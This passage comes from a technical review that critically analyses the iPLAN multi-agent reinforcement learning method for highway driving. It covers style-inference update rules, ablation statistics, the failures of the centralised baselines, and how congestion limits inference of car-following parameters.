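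Wu and colleagues do not give the value of $\eta$. If $\eta$ were 0.1 and the encoder proposed a value of 1 for one of the eight numbers at every step, the estimate would rise from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.19 and 0.271, and reach 0.65 after 10 steps. The neutral guess would still have a weight of $0.9^{10}$, or 35%.

| $\eta$ | Neutral guess's weight after 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | Steps until it falls below 10% |
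|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 77% | 60% | 36% | 45 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 35% | 12% | 22 |
| 0.3 | 17% | 3% | 0.1% | 7 |

A weight of 35% does not mean that 35% of the information is missing. Suppose the proposals average 1 for aggressive drivers and −1 for conservative ones, with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. After three steps at $\eta = 0.1$, the soft estimate averages 0.27 or −0.27, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. This distinguishes the two types almost as well as a plain average of the three proposals would. (In iPLAN the errors are not independent, because consecutive 10-step histories overlap in nine steps, so smoothing removes less noise than in this example.)

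The estimate is hard to interpret because a value of 0.27 could come from an aggressive driver who has been in view for three steps or a mildly aggressive one who has been in view for a minute. Dividing the estimate by $1-(1-\eta)^t$ would correct for the neutral start, but the update rule does not do this. iPLAN's policy has its own memory, so it might learn to account for how long a neighbour has been in view.

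A constant $\eta$ is also an odd choice for the simulated drivers, whose styles never change within an episode. For a fixed style, a plain average of all the proposals so far would make sense, with $\eta$ equal to $1/n$ at the $n$th step. The first proposal would then replace the neutral guess entirely, but the early estimates would be noisy. A constant $\eta$ is better for drivers whose behaviour drifts, because it gradually discards old evidence. Chen and colleagues found that people's time gaps vary between episodes, so iPLAN's rule may suit real drivers better than the simulated ones it was tested on.

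### How long a neighbour stays in view

Whether a slow estimate is useful depends on how long the learner can observe a driver. In chaotic traffic, the iPLAN learners averaged 21.6 m/s. For a learner moving at that speed, an aggressive driver would cross its 200 m field of view in about 11 to 15 seconds, while a conservative driver would take between one minute and almost two and a half. These times are simple calculations for an open road, not measurements from the experiment.

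The time available for a decision is even shorter, because an aggressive driver who comes into view 100 m behind the learner draws level after only five to seven seconds and then pulls away. If iPLAN keeps the parent simulator's default of one decision per second and $\eta$ is 0.1, the neutral guess still has about half the weight when the aggressive driver draws level, and the 10-step history is not yet full. The style estimate may therefore settle only after the drivers who matter most have gone.

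This conclusion depends on the length of a step, which Wu and colleagues do not give in seconds. They describe the 10-step history as covering "the previous few seconds", which would fit steps shorter than one second. With steps of 0.2 seconds, the history would cover two seconds, and the learner would get at least 27 observations before the aggressive driver drew level. The neutral guess would then have a weight of 6% or less.

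A slow style estimate may also do little harm with fast cars, whose speed alone identifies them as aggressive. An aggressive driver stuck behind a car doing 24 m/s is harder to identify, because their speed is the same as a normal driver's. However, the pair will take about 80 seconds to cross the learner's field of view, which leaves time for a delayed inference. The best clue is how closely the aggressive driver follows, but the style encoder lacks this information and would have to rely on indirect signs, such as how sharply the driver brakes and speeds up again. Delayed inference is therefore most useful for drivers who stay nearby and whose speed does not reveal their style, and iPLAN's style module is not well designed for some of them.

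### Gradual updates and updates every ten steps

Wu and colleagues compared the soft update with a "hard" update, which changes the style estimates only every ten steps. The other settings were unchanged. The two versions earned similar rewards in mild traffic, but the soft update did much better in chaotic traffic. From these reward curves, Wu and colleagues conclude that a learner relies more on its style estimates when drivers vary more, so a reliable and flexible estimate matters more.

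Timing alone could explain part of the difference. Hard updates happen at fixed times in the episode, regardless of when a neighbour comes into view. With one-second steps, an aggressive driver crosses the field of view in 11 to 15 seconds, which allows one or two updates to the estimate of that driver's style. If drivers arrive at random times, between a quarter and a half of the aggressive ones approaching from behind would draw level before the first update, while the estimate was still neutral. Soft updates would already have moved the estimate part of the way towards aggressive. Late updates would do more harm in chaotic traffic, which has three times as many aggressive drivers.

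Sudden jumps could also be to blame, since the hard version changes the estimates for all the neighbours together every 10 steps, abruptly changing the policy's inputs. The comparison cannot separate this effect from that of lateness. A version that adopted each new proposal in full at every step would help separate them, since its updates would be prompt but not smooth. Trying several values of $\eta$ would also show how much smoothing is useful.

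The results in Non-Cooperative Navigation were less consistent. All three agents in the easy scenario are learners, and the hard scenario adds a fourth that moves at random. A version of iPLAN with hard updates and no instant module did best in the easy scenario and worst in the hard one. The full method with soft updates came second in the easy scenario and first in the hard one.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the hard version failed to capture the greater variety of agents. Another possible explanation is that the soft update helps by filtering out noise, not by recognising variety. An agent that moves at random has no style, but a few random moves in the same direction can look like one. A hard update keeps this false impression until the next update, while a soft update gives each proposal only a small weight.

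### Learning a partner over repeated encounters

Updating estimates at intervals comes from earlier methods for agents that repeatedly meet the same partner. Wu and colleagues name two methods now known as LILI and RILI among their inspirations. LILI represents a partner's strategy as a short list of numbers and tracks how the strategy changes in response to the learner's behaviour. RILI is meant to help a learner adapt to new partners.

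In such a setting, it is natural to update at the end of each encounter. Suppose a robot plays 50 rounds of a game against one person who changes tactics between rounds. Each finished round is a complete example of one tactic, and the robot can use what it has learned in the next round. Halfway through a round, the robot has less evidence, and an estimate that keeps changing could make its play erratic.

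Highway driving has no such rounds, so iPLAN creates artificial ones for its hard updates by cutting each episode into pieces. These cuts do not correspond to anything the neighbouring drivers do. Wu and colleagues object more generally that many methods of this kind assume the same opponents from one episode to the next, whereas a driver constantly meets strangers. An iPLAN learner carries over general experience in its network weights but must start from a neutral estimate for every driver.

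iPLAN gives something up in return. Because it treats strategies as fixed within an episode, its style estimate does not represent how the learner's own behaviour might change another driver's strategy. LILI was designed for exactly that. For a car that passes in 15 seconds, the loss is probably small. It would matter more if a learner drove beside the same person for several minutes and repeatedly cut in, because the person might stop leaving gaps.

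### A lane-change model with a similar division

In *An Intention-Driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-Traffic Environments*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also separate lasting driving style from momentary interaction. Before their automated car changes lanes, it has to predict whether the driver who would end up behind it will cooperate. They developed the method with recordings of real traffic rather than scripted drivers.

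The method starts with six figures for each driver: the average, maximum and standard deviation of speed, and the same three for acceleration. A clustering algorithm uses them to sort drivers into aggressive, normal and conservative groups, and a neural network learns to assign new drivers to these groups. Two further networks then produce scores between 0 and 1. One bases its score on the driver's style, speed and acceleration, and the other on the distances and relative speeds between vehicles. The final cooperation score is a weighted average,

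$$c_{\text{final}}=\alpha\,c_{\text{style}}+(1-\alpha)\,c_{\text{interaction}},$$

where a learned "gate" sets $\alpha$ according to the current situation.

Suppose an aggressive driver gets a style score of 0.2 but has just slowed down and left a large gap, which gives an interaction score of 0.8. If $\alpha$ is 0.25, the final score is 0.65, and the driver appears fairly cooperative. If $\alpha$ is 0.75, the final score is 0.35.

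Qiu and colleagues' formula averages two different kinds of evidence about one moment. iPLAN's soft update looks similar, but it averages an old and a new estimate of the same thing, so it determines how fast the estimate changes. Qiu and colleagues' gate depends on the vehicles' current motion, but not on how long the car has observed the driver or how confident the style classifier is. A style label based on a brief observation can therefore get as much weight as one based on a minute of driving.

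A cooperation score is easier to interpret than iPLAN's eight unlabelled numbers, and an engineer could check whether it falls when a driver closes a gap. But a single score doesn't show why a driver received it. A considerate driver with no room to spare and an aggressive driver who happens to have left a large gap could both score 0.5, yet might react very differently once the automated car starts to move over. iPLAN passes both of its estimates to the policy, which can treat such drivers differently.

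Qiu and colleagues report 96.98% accuracy in classifying whether a driver changed lanes or stayed. The data come from 307 lane changes on a California freeway, cut into 5,295 two-second samples. Drivers kept their lane in 69% of the samples, so always predicting "stay" would be 69% accurate. The result shows that the method reproduces people's decisions well, but it does not directly test the cooperation score, because the recordings do not include how willing the other driver was to make room.

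They also smoothed the recordings with a five-second filter. If the filter is centred on each moment, as is common, the data for that moment include up to 2.5 seconds of later motion. A car on the road would not have that information when it had to decide, and waiting for it would delay the inference further.

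## What happened when the mix of drivers changed

Wu and colleagues presented iPLAN at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2023. In their main highway experiment, they trained six methods in mild traffic, where 80% of the scripted drivers are normal, and again in chaotic traffic, where 40% are. Two of the methods, QMIX and MAPPO, are centralised. A third, IPPO, is decentralised. iPLAN adds the instant and style modules to IPPO, and the other two methods are iPLAN with only one of these modules.

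The table gives the results of 64 test episodes for each method and mix. Each episode has five learners and lasts 90 steps, so a success rate of 67.5% means 216 of 320 learners avoided a crash. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are about ±4 to 7 percentage points.

| Method | Success, mild | Success, chaotic | Steps survived, mild | Steps survived, chaotic | Speed, mild (m/s) | Speed, chaotic (m/s) |
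|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 67.5% | 19.7% | 76.0 | 39.4 | 21.2 | 27.1 |
| MAPPO | 32.8% | 16.3% | 48.9 | 42.3 | 27.9 | 29.5 |
| IPPO | 49.1% | 42.5% | 66.1 | 67.0 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| Instant inference only | 68.4% | 61.9% | 75.5 | 71.2 | 22.1 | 20.9 |
| Style inference only | 45.6% | 35.3% | 64.1 | 63.2 | 22.6 | 21.7 |
| iPLAN (both) | 68.4% | 67.8% | 70.6 | 76.2 | 22.9 | 21.6 |

iPLAN had the highest success rate in chaotic traffic by a wide margin over QMIX, MAPPO and IPPO. The "48.1% higher success rate" in the paper's abstract is the gap over QMIX in percentage points, so iPLAN's rate was more than three times as high. In mild traffic, however, iPLAN and QMIX were practically level, with 219 and 216 successful vehicles.

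QMIX's success rate fell by 48 points when the mix changed, much more than those of the decentralised methods. IPPO, which makes no explicit estimates of its neighbours, lost 6.6 points, though its vehicles survived slightly longer on average. Averaged over IPPO and the three versions of iPLAN, the success rate fell by 6.0 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 10.6. (This interval and those below are calculated from the published ones, treating the tests as independent, and don't include random variation between training runs.) The chaotic mix was therefore probably harder for the decentralised methods, but only moderately.

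They also drove more slowly in chaotic traffic. iPLAN's success rate hardly changed, but its average speed fell by 1.3 m/s, the largest drop of the four. Some of the extra difficulty may therefore show up as lost speed instead of crashes.

### What each module added

The separate contributions of the modules are easier to see as differences in success rate.

| Change | Mild, points (95% interval) | Chaotic, points (95% interval) |
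|---|---|---|
| Add instant inference to IPPO | +19.4 (9.5 to 29.3) | +19.4 (9.8 to 29.0) |
| Add style inference to IPPO | −3.4 (−13.1 to 6.3) | −7.2 (−16.3 to 1.9) |
| Add style inference to instant inference | 0.0 (−8.9 to 8.9) | +5.9 (−2.8 to 14.7) |

Instant inference saved exactly 62 more vehicles out of 320 in each mix. In chaotic traffic, the success rate was 35.3% for the version with only style inference and 67.8% for the full iPLAN. More cautious driving can't explain a difference that large, because the two drove at almost the same speed. The version with only instant inference did drive 1.4 m/s slower than IPPO there, so instant inference may have made the learners somewhat more cautious.

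The evidence for style inference is much weaker. The success rate was lower with style inference alone in both mixes, although chance could account for either drop. Adding it to instant inference made no difference in mild traffic. In chaotic traffic, 19 more vehicles succeeded with both kinds of inference, but the confidence intervals of the two versions overlap. The plausible range for this gain includes zero, so it does not support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the result "clearly indicates" that vehicles need the style module to survive in chaotic traffic. They are more cautious in their limitations section, where they say that one kind of inference may be enough in simpler or mixed conditions.

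They also suggest that learners depend more on instant inference in mild traffic, where other drivers' paths are more predictable, and more on style inference in chaotic traffic. Instant inference added the same amount to the success rate in both mixes, so the success rates do not show it becoming less useful in chaotic traffic. Style inference added 5.9 points more in chaotic traffic than in mild traffic, which is consistent with it becoming more useful, but the interval for that difference runs from −6.5 to 18.4 and so includes zero.

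Survival times support their interpretation better. Adding style inference to instant inference shortened average survival by 5.0 steps in mild traffic but lengthened it by 5.0 steps in chaotic traffic. The difference between these two effects is 9.9 steps, with an interval from 2.6 to 17.2, so luck in the test episodes probably doesn't fully explain it.

The loss in mild traffic is odd, because the success rates there were identical. If every successful vehicle lasted the full 90 steps, the average crash came at step

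$$\frac{S-90p}{1-p},$$

where $S$ is the average survival time and $p$ is the success rate. That gives step 28 for the full iPLAN and step 44 for the version with only instant inference. The full method had the same number of crashes, but they happened earlier. One could blame style estimates that had not yet settled, but the same should then have happened in chaotic traffic, where the full method's crashes came later on average (step 47, against step 41 without style inference).

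A difference between two training runs could produce this kind of pattern even if the mix of drivers had no effect. Wu and colleagues say they averaged their highway results over five runs, but they do not give each run's success rate. It is also unclear how the runs contributed to the table, because 64 test episodes do not divide evenly among five runs.

It is also unclear why style inference does harm on its own. One possible reason is that the module gives the policy eight more numbers for each vehicle, on top of the five for its identity, position and velocity, and the meaning of those eight keeps changing while the encoder trains. However, the instant module adds even more numbers, and it helped. Style estimates may instead become useful only when the instant module combines them with the positions of nearby cars. In chaotic traffic, the effect of style inference was 13.1 points better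 with instant inference than without it, with an interval from 0.5 to 25.7. This is some evidence that the modules work better together, but it doesn't show that style inference is worth adding.

The full method did better in Non-Cooperative Navigation, the simpler environment with agents and landmarks. It earned the most reward there, and its results varied less than those of IPPO or the version with only instant inference. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that style inference stabilises the agents' strategies. However, the agents there differ in size and acceleration, and one moves at random in the harder scenario, so "style" means something different from a driver's preferred gap.

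A more direct test of whether learners depend on style estimates would be to swap the estimates that a trained iPLAN learner receives for its neighbours, giving it a conservative driver's estimate for an aggressive driver. If it crashed no more often than before, it was probably making little use of the estimates. Removing the module before training tests something different, because the learner can then find other ways to drive safely.

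### Why the centralised methods may have failed

Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results of QMIX and MAPPO to the absence of consensus among agents in heterogeneous environments. For QMIX in particular, they blame the effect of heterogeneity on credit assignment, the task of working out how much each learner contributed to a shared reward. The poor results are surprising at first because both methods use centralised training, which Rahmani and colleagues describe as the dominant way to deal with other learners' changing policies.

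The consensus explanation fits Non-Cooperative Navigation, where QMIX and MAPPO earned negative rewards in both scenarios. Three learners must spread out over three landmarks, but each is drawn to the nearest one and nobody assigns destinations. They receive a large bonus only if they all reach landmarks without conflict. On the highway, learners need to agree with each other much less because most of their neighbours are scripted.

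QMIX cannot accurately value joint actions when one agent's best action depends on what another does, a known weakness that could matter on a highway. Suppose learners A and B could each move into the same gap. If only one moves, the pair gains 1. If neither moves, it gains nothing, and if both move, they crash and lose 2. QMIX's combined value can never fall when one agent's estimate rises. If A rates moving above staying, QMIX must therefore value "both move" at least as highly as "only B moves", although the true values are −2 and 1. If A rates staying higher, QMIX must value "neither moves" at least as highly as "only A moves", which is also wrong.

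There is some evidence that this restriction causes trouble in the same simulator. *Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that QMIX learned much more slowly at a Highway-Env intersection than a variant designed for problems of this type. But QMIX has the same restriction in mild traffic, where it did as well as iPLAN, so the restriction alone cannot explain why it collapsed when the mix of drivers changed.

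The shared reward may be a better explanation. QMIX and MAPPO train on the sum of all five learners' rewards. Suppose each learner's total reward varies independently from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 10. The sum has a standard deviation of about 22 (10 × √5), so detecting that one learner's lane change was worth an extra 2 points takes about five times as many episodes as it would from that learner's reward alone. If aggressive drivers make crashes harder to foresee, the chaotic mix would add to this noise. Training a version of MAPPO on individual rewards while keeping its central critic would help test this, but Wu and colleagues do not report one.

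The number of possible combinations of states and actions may add to the difficulty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that this number grows rapidly with the number of agents, which makes training less efficient. Five learners with five options each have 3,125 possible joint actions at every step. QMIX avoids searching through them all, but it still has to learn a combined value that distinguishes good combinations from bad ones.

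Whatever the cause, the immediate problem seems to have been speed. QMIX drove at 21.2 m/s in mild traffic and 27.1 m/s in chaotic traffic, and MAPPO was fast in both. Normal and conservative drivers prefer 23 to 25 m/s, so a learner driving at 27 or 29 m/s keeps catching up with them. Wu and colleagues say that such policies exploit the speed reward but collide more often and get less reward in the long run.

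*IntNet* (2026), which describes a method for vehicles that share their predicted intentions, reports similar behaviour from other algorithms. In a lane-merging task that required close cooperation, these algorithms learned inconsistently and often drove faster but less safely. This suggests that fast, careless driving may be a common result when learners fail to coordinate, rather than a specific response to varied driving styles.

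Training with a central critic does not always fail in difficult traffic. *Resolve Highway Conflict in Multi-Autonomous Vehicle Controls with Local State Attention* (2025) adds an attention network to MAPPO for vehicles merging from a ramp. The method trained stably in high-density mixed traffic, where common baselines did not learn a proper policy. That task differs from iPLAN's highway, so the result does not show that the same addition would make MAPPO succeed there.

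### Adding the modules to QMIX and MAPPO

In response to reviewers, Wu and colleagues combined iPLAN's two inference modules with each centralised method. They trained each combination once in chaotic traffic and tested it in 32 episodes after 1.2 million training steps.

| Method | Success | Average reward | Steps survived | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 38.1% | 54.3 | 46.0 | 23.5 |
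| iPLAN-QMIX | 54.4% | 50.5 | 65.0 | 23.9 |
| MAPPO | 26.9% | 43.7 | 44.6 | 29.9 |
| iPLAN-MAPPO | 23.8% | 42.2 | 42.2 | 29.9 |
| iPLAN | 64.4% | 56.5 | 74.9 | 22.0 |

The modules raised QMIX's success rate by 16 points, and its vehicles survived 19 steps longer at about the same speed, but the average reward fell. Wu and colleagues conclude from this test that iPLAN-QMIX was no better than QMIX, although elsewhere they say, based on different reward curves, that the modules did improve it.

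QMIX's reward in the table seems too high for its survival time. Under the published weights, a learner can earn at most 0.5 per step, but iPLAN averaged about 0.75. The totals probably use Highway-Env's default rescaling, which puts each step's reward between 0 and 1. On that scale, a vehicle that survives 46 steps can earn at most 46, so QMIX's 54.3 should be impossible. The other four rows fit this scale to within 0.02. In a separate test with three training runs, QMIX averaged 46.6 after 1 million steps and 47.7 after 1.45 million, both below the hybrid's 50.5. The hybrid's apparently lower reward may therefore come from an error in the table, and the modules may have helped QMIX on every measure except speed, which barely changed.

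The predictions did not improve MAPPO's performance. It drove at 29.9 m/s with or without them, almost exactly the speed that earns the full reward. Because it never slowed down, knowing that the car ahead was about to brake was of little use. The lack of improvement could be due to a bad policy learned in training rather than poor predictions.

Wu and colleagues also tried a version of iPLAN in which the five learners shared the weights of their inference networks. Its average reward was 52.9, compared with 56.5 for the standard version. They say sharing made performance worse because the learners' policies differ. However, the p-value was 0.195, so a gap at least this large would arise about one time in five if the two versions were equally good. The test used only one training run of each version, which is too few to determine whether learners should share these networks.

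### How the results held up in repeat tests

For another set of tests, Wu and colleagues revised their code and trained iPLAN, QMIX, MAPPO and IPPO three times each in chaotic traffic. They paused training at regular intervals and tested the policies in 32 episodes per run. The table gives the average reward at four stages of training.

| Training steps | iPLAN | IPPO | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
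| 200,000 | 45.9 | 46.5 | 44.7 | 43.3 |
| 500,000 | 50.6 | 54.0 | 44.5 | 41.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 54.4 | 50.8 | 46.6 | 41.9 |
| 1,450,000 | 53.5 | 49.5 | 47.7 | 42.9 |

iPLAN beat all three other methods at the last two stages, with p-values below 0.05. At 200,000 steps, none of the differences was statistically significant. At 500,000 steps, IPPO was ahead of iPLAN by 3.4 points, with a p-value of 0.040. Wu and colleagues sum up the tests by saying that iPLAN outperforms all the baselines and that the p-values show statistical significance, but this is true only of the later stages.

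IPPO's reward fell after 500,000 steps, so its result depends on when training stops. Its best average in the table was 54.0, and iPLAN's was 54.4. Saving each method's policy at regular intervals and keeping the best one might have nearly eliminated the difference in reward. Luck probably raised both best scores a little, but the comparison suggests that part of iPLAN's advantage is that its policy stays good as training continues. The tests include no success rates for IPPO, so it is unclear whether its crash rate also came close to iPLAN's.

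The p-values also make the results look more certain than they are. They match a calculation that treats the 96 test episodes for each method as independent, but those episodes come from only three trained policies. If one IPPO run produced a poor policy, the reward would be lower in all 32 of its episodes. Comparing the methods on each run's average reward would be a fairer test, though with so few runs it could detect only large differences.

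QMIX's success rate changed the most between tests, from 19.7% in the main experiment to 38.1% in the later single run, where its speed was 23.5 m/s instead of 27.1 m/s. Compared with the 67.5% it achieved in mild traffic, its success rate was about 48 points lower in the main experiment and 29 points lower in the later run. iPLAN was more consistent, at 67.8% and 64.4%. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the comparison in mild traffic, so it is unclear whether QMIX's result there would also have changed.

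### Variety, aggression and later comparisons

Even if every number held up, the experiment could not show that variety itself caused the extra crashes, because chaotic traffic is also faster and has more drivers who follow closely and brake late. (The average preferred time gap is still 1.5 s in both mixes, since the additional conservative drivers balance the aggressive ones.)

Later studies use designs that could separate these effects. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, tests planners in all-aggressive, all-normal and all-cautious traffic, and in a mixture of the three. If variety is the problem, a planner should do worse in the mixture than its results in uniform traffic would predict. *MAPPO-PIS* (2024), which adds shared intentions to MAPPO, also switches between identical and varied drivers while keeping the number of vehicles in the same range.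 Its merging task, built in Highway-Env, has aggressive, normal and timid drivers.

Wu and colleagues do not report how accurately iPLAN predicts motion in each mix, or whether its eight style numbers distinguish the three types of driver. It is therefore unclear whether style inference added little in mild traffic because the estimates were poor or because even accurate estimates helped little. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) reports the accuracy of estimated traits and intentions alongside completion and collision rates. In one comparison, the network design that recognised drivers better also completed more runs.

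The experiment also doesn't compare iPLAN with a fully informed learner. iPLAN's 67.8% success rate in chaotic traffic would be close to the limit if such a learner reached 70%, but iPLAN would be missing most of the benefit of knowing driving styles if the learner reached 95%.

No published study appears to have independently repeated the iPLAN experiment or directly compared a newer method with iPLAN. *IntNet* compares its method with three other communication methods and a version without communication, and *MAPPO-PIS* compares its method with MAPPO and two other multi-agent algorithms. *IntNet* reports that its vehicles reached a high success rate on a highway after about 100,000 training episodes, half as many as the methods it was compared with needed. But these vehicles tell each other what they intend to do, whereas an iPLAN learner must infer this from motion alone, so the result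 does not show which method infers intentions better.

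## How congestion changes what can be inferred

Wu and colleagues' main highway experiment varied the mix of drivers but kept the density setting the same. Density, the number of vehicles per kilometre of lane, also affects inference, because it determines which of a driver's traits influence the car's motion and therefore which traits another vehicle could infer by watching.

In free flow, the car ahead is too far away to affect a driver, and drivers travel close to their desired speeds. In denser traffic, a driver catches up with a slower car and follows it, matching its speed at a distance the driver finds acceptable. Congestion begins when density is high enough to force speeds down. Drivers then follow the car ahead nearly all the time and often have to stop, however fast they would like to go.

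### How far apart drivers settle

The IDM gives a precise version of this. Suppose a car follows another at a constant speed $v$. Its acceleration and closing rate are both zero, so the desired gap is just $s_0 + vT$, and the IDM formula becomes

$$0 = 1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s_0+vT}{s}\right)^2 .$$

Solving for $s$ gives the equilibrium gap, the distance at which the driver neither speeds up nor slows down:

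$$s_e=\frac{s_0+vT}{\sqrt{1-(v/v_0)^4}} .$$

The table applies this to Sunberg and Kochenderfer's timid, normal and aggressive drivers. The last two columns give the density of a lane where every driver is that type and every car is 5 m long.

| Driver | Gap at 25 m/s | Gap at 5 m/s | Vehicles per km at 25 m/s | Vehicles per km at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 92 m | 14 m | 10 | 53 |
| Normal | 48 m | 9.5 m | 19 | 69 |
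| Aggressive | 27 m | 5 m | 31 | 100 |

At 25 m/s, desired speed has a large effect on the gap. The timid driver wants to go only slightly faster, at 27.8 m/s, so has little reason to close up. This driver leaves a gap of 92 m, which takes 3.7 seconds to cover, although the driver's preferred time gap is 2.0 seconds. If the same driver wanted to go 38.9 m/s, the gap would shrink to 59 m. At 5 m/s, the same change in desired speed changes the gap by only about 5 mm. In slow traffic, the gap is practically $s_0 + vT$, which doesn't depend on desired speed.

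Once a driver on an empty road has finished accelerating, an observer can infer only the driver's desired speed. The preferred time gap and minimum distance have no effect without a car ahead, so the observer can't tell whether the driver habitually tailgates.

When a driver follows at one steady speed, an observer sees only one gap, which depends on several parameters. A gap of 9.5 m at 5 m/s fits a minimum distance of 2 m and a time gap of 1.5 s, but it also fits 4.5 m and 1.0 s, or 7 m and 0.5 s. To tell these apart, the observer needs to see the driver at a second speed. At 10 m/s, the normal driver settles about 17.1 m back. The extra 5 m/s adds 7.6 m to the gap, so the time gap is about 1.5 s. The other two combinations would have produced gaps of about 14.5 m and 12 m.

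At higher speeds, differences in desired speed make the gap more ambiguous. The timid driver's 92 m gap at 25 m/s would also fit a driver who wants to travel at 38.9 m/s but prefers a time gap of 3.2 s. The timid driver is already close to their desired speed, whereas the other would accelerate as soon as the lane cleared. Maximum acceleration and comfortable braking do not appear in the equilibrium formula, so they cannot be inferred from steady following.

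The formula also shows why density and composition are hard to vary independently. At 50 vehicles per kilometre, each 5 m car has a gap of 15 m. A lane of timid drivers would then be in a jam, moving at about 5.5 m/s, while a lane of aggressive drivers would just be slow, at nearly 15 m/s. In the iPLAN highway, the average time gap is the same in mild and chaotic traffic, which should limit this effect.

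### Recordings with no free driving

Treiber and Kesting (2013), in *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models*, examined the effect of fitting the IDM to a recording that lacks some driving situations. Three people drove a car along a German city street while its instruments recorded speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead ten times a second. Treiber and Kesting classified each moment as cruising, free acceleration, approaching, following or standing. A recording is "complete" if it contains every situation needed to estimate the model's parameters. Cruising is needed to estimate the desired speed, steady following for the time gap, creeping or standing for the minimum distance, and changes of speed for maximum acceleration and comfortable braking.

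One rush-hour recording contained no cruising. The driver spent 72% of the time following another car and only 2% approaching a slower car from a distance. The best-fitting desired speed was about 1,000 km/h, but any value above 72 km/h (20 m/s) fitted about equally well. The estimate for comfortable braking, 6.9 m/s², was also implausible. However, the time gap of 1.03 s, the minimum distance of 2.25 m and the acceleration of 1.22 m/s² were all plausible.

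Treiber and Kesting then repeated the fit with the two badly determined parameters fixed. They set desired speed to twice the highest speed in the recording and comfortable braking to twice the hardest braking. The time gap and minimum distance each changed by 0.01, and the acceleration did not change. An observer in a jam can therefore estimate some traits well, such as how closely a driver follows, even when the estimates of others, such as desired speed, are unreliable.

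The variety of driving situations in a recording matters more than its length. Treiber and Kesting found that 52 seconds of one car's motion on an American city street were enough for all five parameters to affect the fit. The car accelerated freely, cruised briefly, approached a standing vehicle, followed another car and stopped. When they dropped the first 16 seconds, which included the free driving, they could estimate only lower limits for desired speed and acceleration.

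In the same car's data, an intention could also be mistaken for a driving style. About 11 seconds before changing lanes, the car began to speed up and close the gap to the car in front. Fitting the IDM to that stretch would produce a negative time gap, which makes no sense as a driver's preference. Treiber and Kesting think the driver was probably preparing for the lane change.

Observing a car only once a second, as a learner does by default in Highway-Env, does little harm to this kind of estimate. In another of the German recordings, the fitted time gap was 1.20 s with ten observations a second and 1.22 s with one. It fell to 0.87 s when the observations were five seconds apart.

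Zhu and colleagues fitted the IDM to Shanghai drivers using only periods with another car less than 120 m ahead, which excluded free flow. Their results also suggest that desired speed is hard to infer from such data. The fitted desired speeds averaged 106 km/h, compared with 82 km/h when estimated directly from observed driving, and their 95th percentile was 150 km/h, the highest value allowed in the fit. Across the 42 drivers, the correlation between fitted and observed values was only 0.33 for desired speed, 0.44 for the time gap and −0.07 for comfortable braking. The time gap had the highest correlation, as one would expect from following data, but even that was modest.

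### Identifiable in theory and in practice

A parameter is identifiable if an observer could in principle recover it from the motion. *Identifiability of car-following dynamics* (Wang, Delle Monache and Work, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of identifiability. Structural identifiability concerns whether two different sets of parameters could ever produce exactly the same motion, assuming perfect data. Practical identifiability concerns whether the parameters can be recovered from a particular recording, and can allow for measurement errors.

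In theory, a perfect record of the gap alone is enough to distinguish the IDM's true parameters from all similar ones, for almost any starting position and speed. This holds even if the car in front never changes speed, because the way the follower settles into its equilibrium gap depends on all five parameters. The exception is a follower that starts at the equilibrium gap behind a car moving at constant speed. The gap then stays the same, and a single value is not enough to determine five parameters. This happens when traffic crawls at a steady speed, but not in stop-and-go traffic.

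For the practical test, Wang and colleagues searched for two sets of parameters that were as different as possible but produced almost identical gaps. The simulated car started 72.7 m behind its leader at 32.5 m/s, and the leader's speed varied. The table shows the most different pair found for the IDM with nearly error-free data.

| Parameter | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | 10.6 m | 8.4 m |
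| Desired time gap | 2.79 s | 2.90 s |
| Desired speed | 35.8 m/s | 35.8 m/s |
| Maximum acceleration | 2.56 m/s² | 2.49 m/s² |
| Comfortable braking | 3.4 m/s² | 3.4 m/s² |

Set A has a larger minimum distance and a shorter time gap, which is the trade-off from the steady-speed formula, and the two sets require the same distance at about 19 m/s. The sets are still only 0.05 apart on a scale where 1 is the full width of the allowed ranges, so Wang and colleagues count the IDM as practically identifiable here. A simpler model, often used to describe adaptive cruise control, scored 0.58 in the same test, because one of its parameters could be either 1 or 0.001 without changing the motion.

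But when they allowed for moderate measurement errors, none of the four models they tested was practically identifiable, because very different parameters could produce gaps within the permitted error. According to Wang and colleagues, even the best fits to real recordings leave an average squared error of 1 to 2 m² in the gap, which means a typical error of at least 1 m. Desired speed changed the timid driver's gap at 5 m/s by 5 mm, which is about 200 times smaller. Desired speed may be identifiable in stop-and-go traffic in theory, but on a real road its effect would be too small to distinguish from these errors.

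The results come from one starting position and one leader, at highway speed. The search can also miss the most different pair, so the true ambiguity may be greater. A simulated learner has exact positions, so it could in principle detect differences that a car on the road could not.

### What people do in real jams

So far, congestion seems to hide desired speed but reveal following distance, though real drivers are less orderly than this suggests. *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (Hou, Kusari and Lin, 2024) used recordings from a project near Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which 160 people drove instrumented cars. It counted a stretch of driving as congested if the driver braked at least once every 90 seconds, averaged no more than 40 km/h between braking events, and was on a highway for at least half of the stretch. This produced 56 car-following sequences,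 totalling 1.94 hours.

They fitted five models to this traffic, each with a single set of parameters for all drivers. Three were the IDM, a variant of it designed for adaptive cruise control (ACC), and the Gipps model, in which drivers choose a speed that lets them stop safely. The other two were the optimal velocity model (OVM), in which drivers adjust towards a speed that suits the current gap, and the full velocity difference model (FVDM), which adds a response to the difference in speed from the car ahead.

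| Model | Fitted desired speed | Fitted minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gipps | 12.5 m/s | 1.8 m |
| ACC | 13.9 m/s | 2.2 m |
| OVM | 15.2 m/s | 2.8 m |
| FVDM | 22.0 m/s | 2.3 m |
| IDM | 40.0 m/s | 4.3 m |

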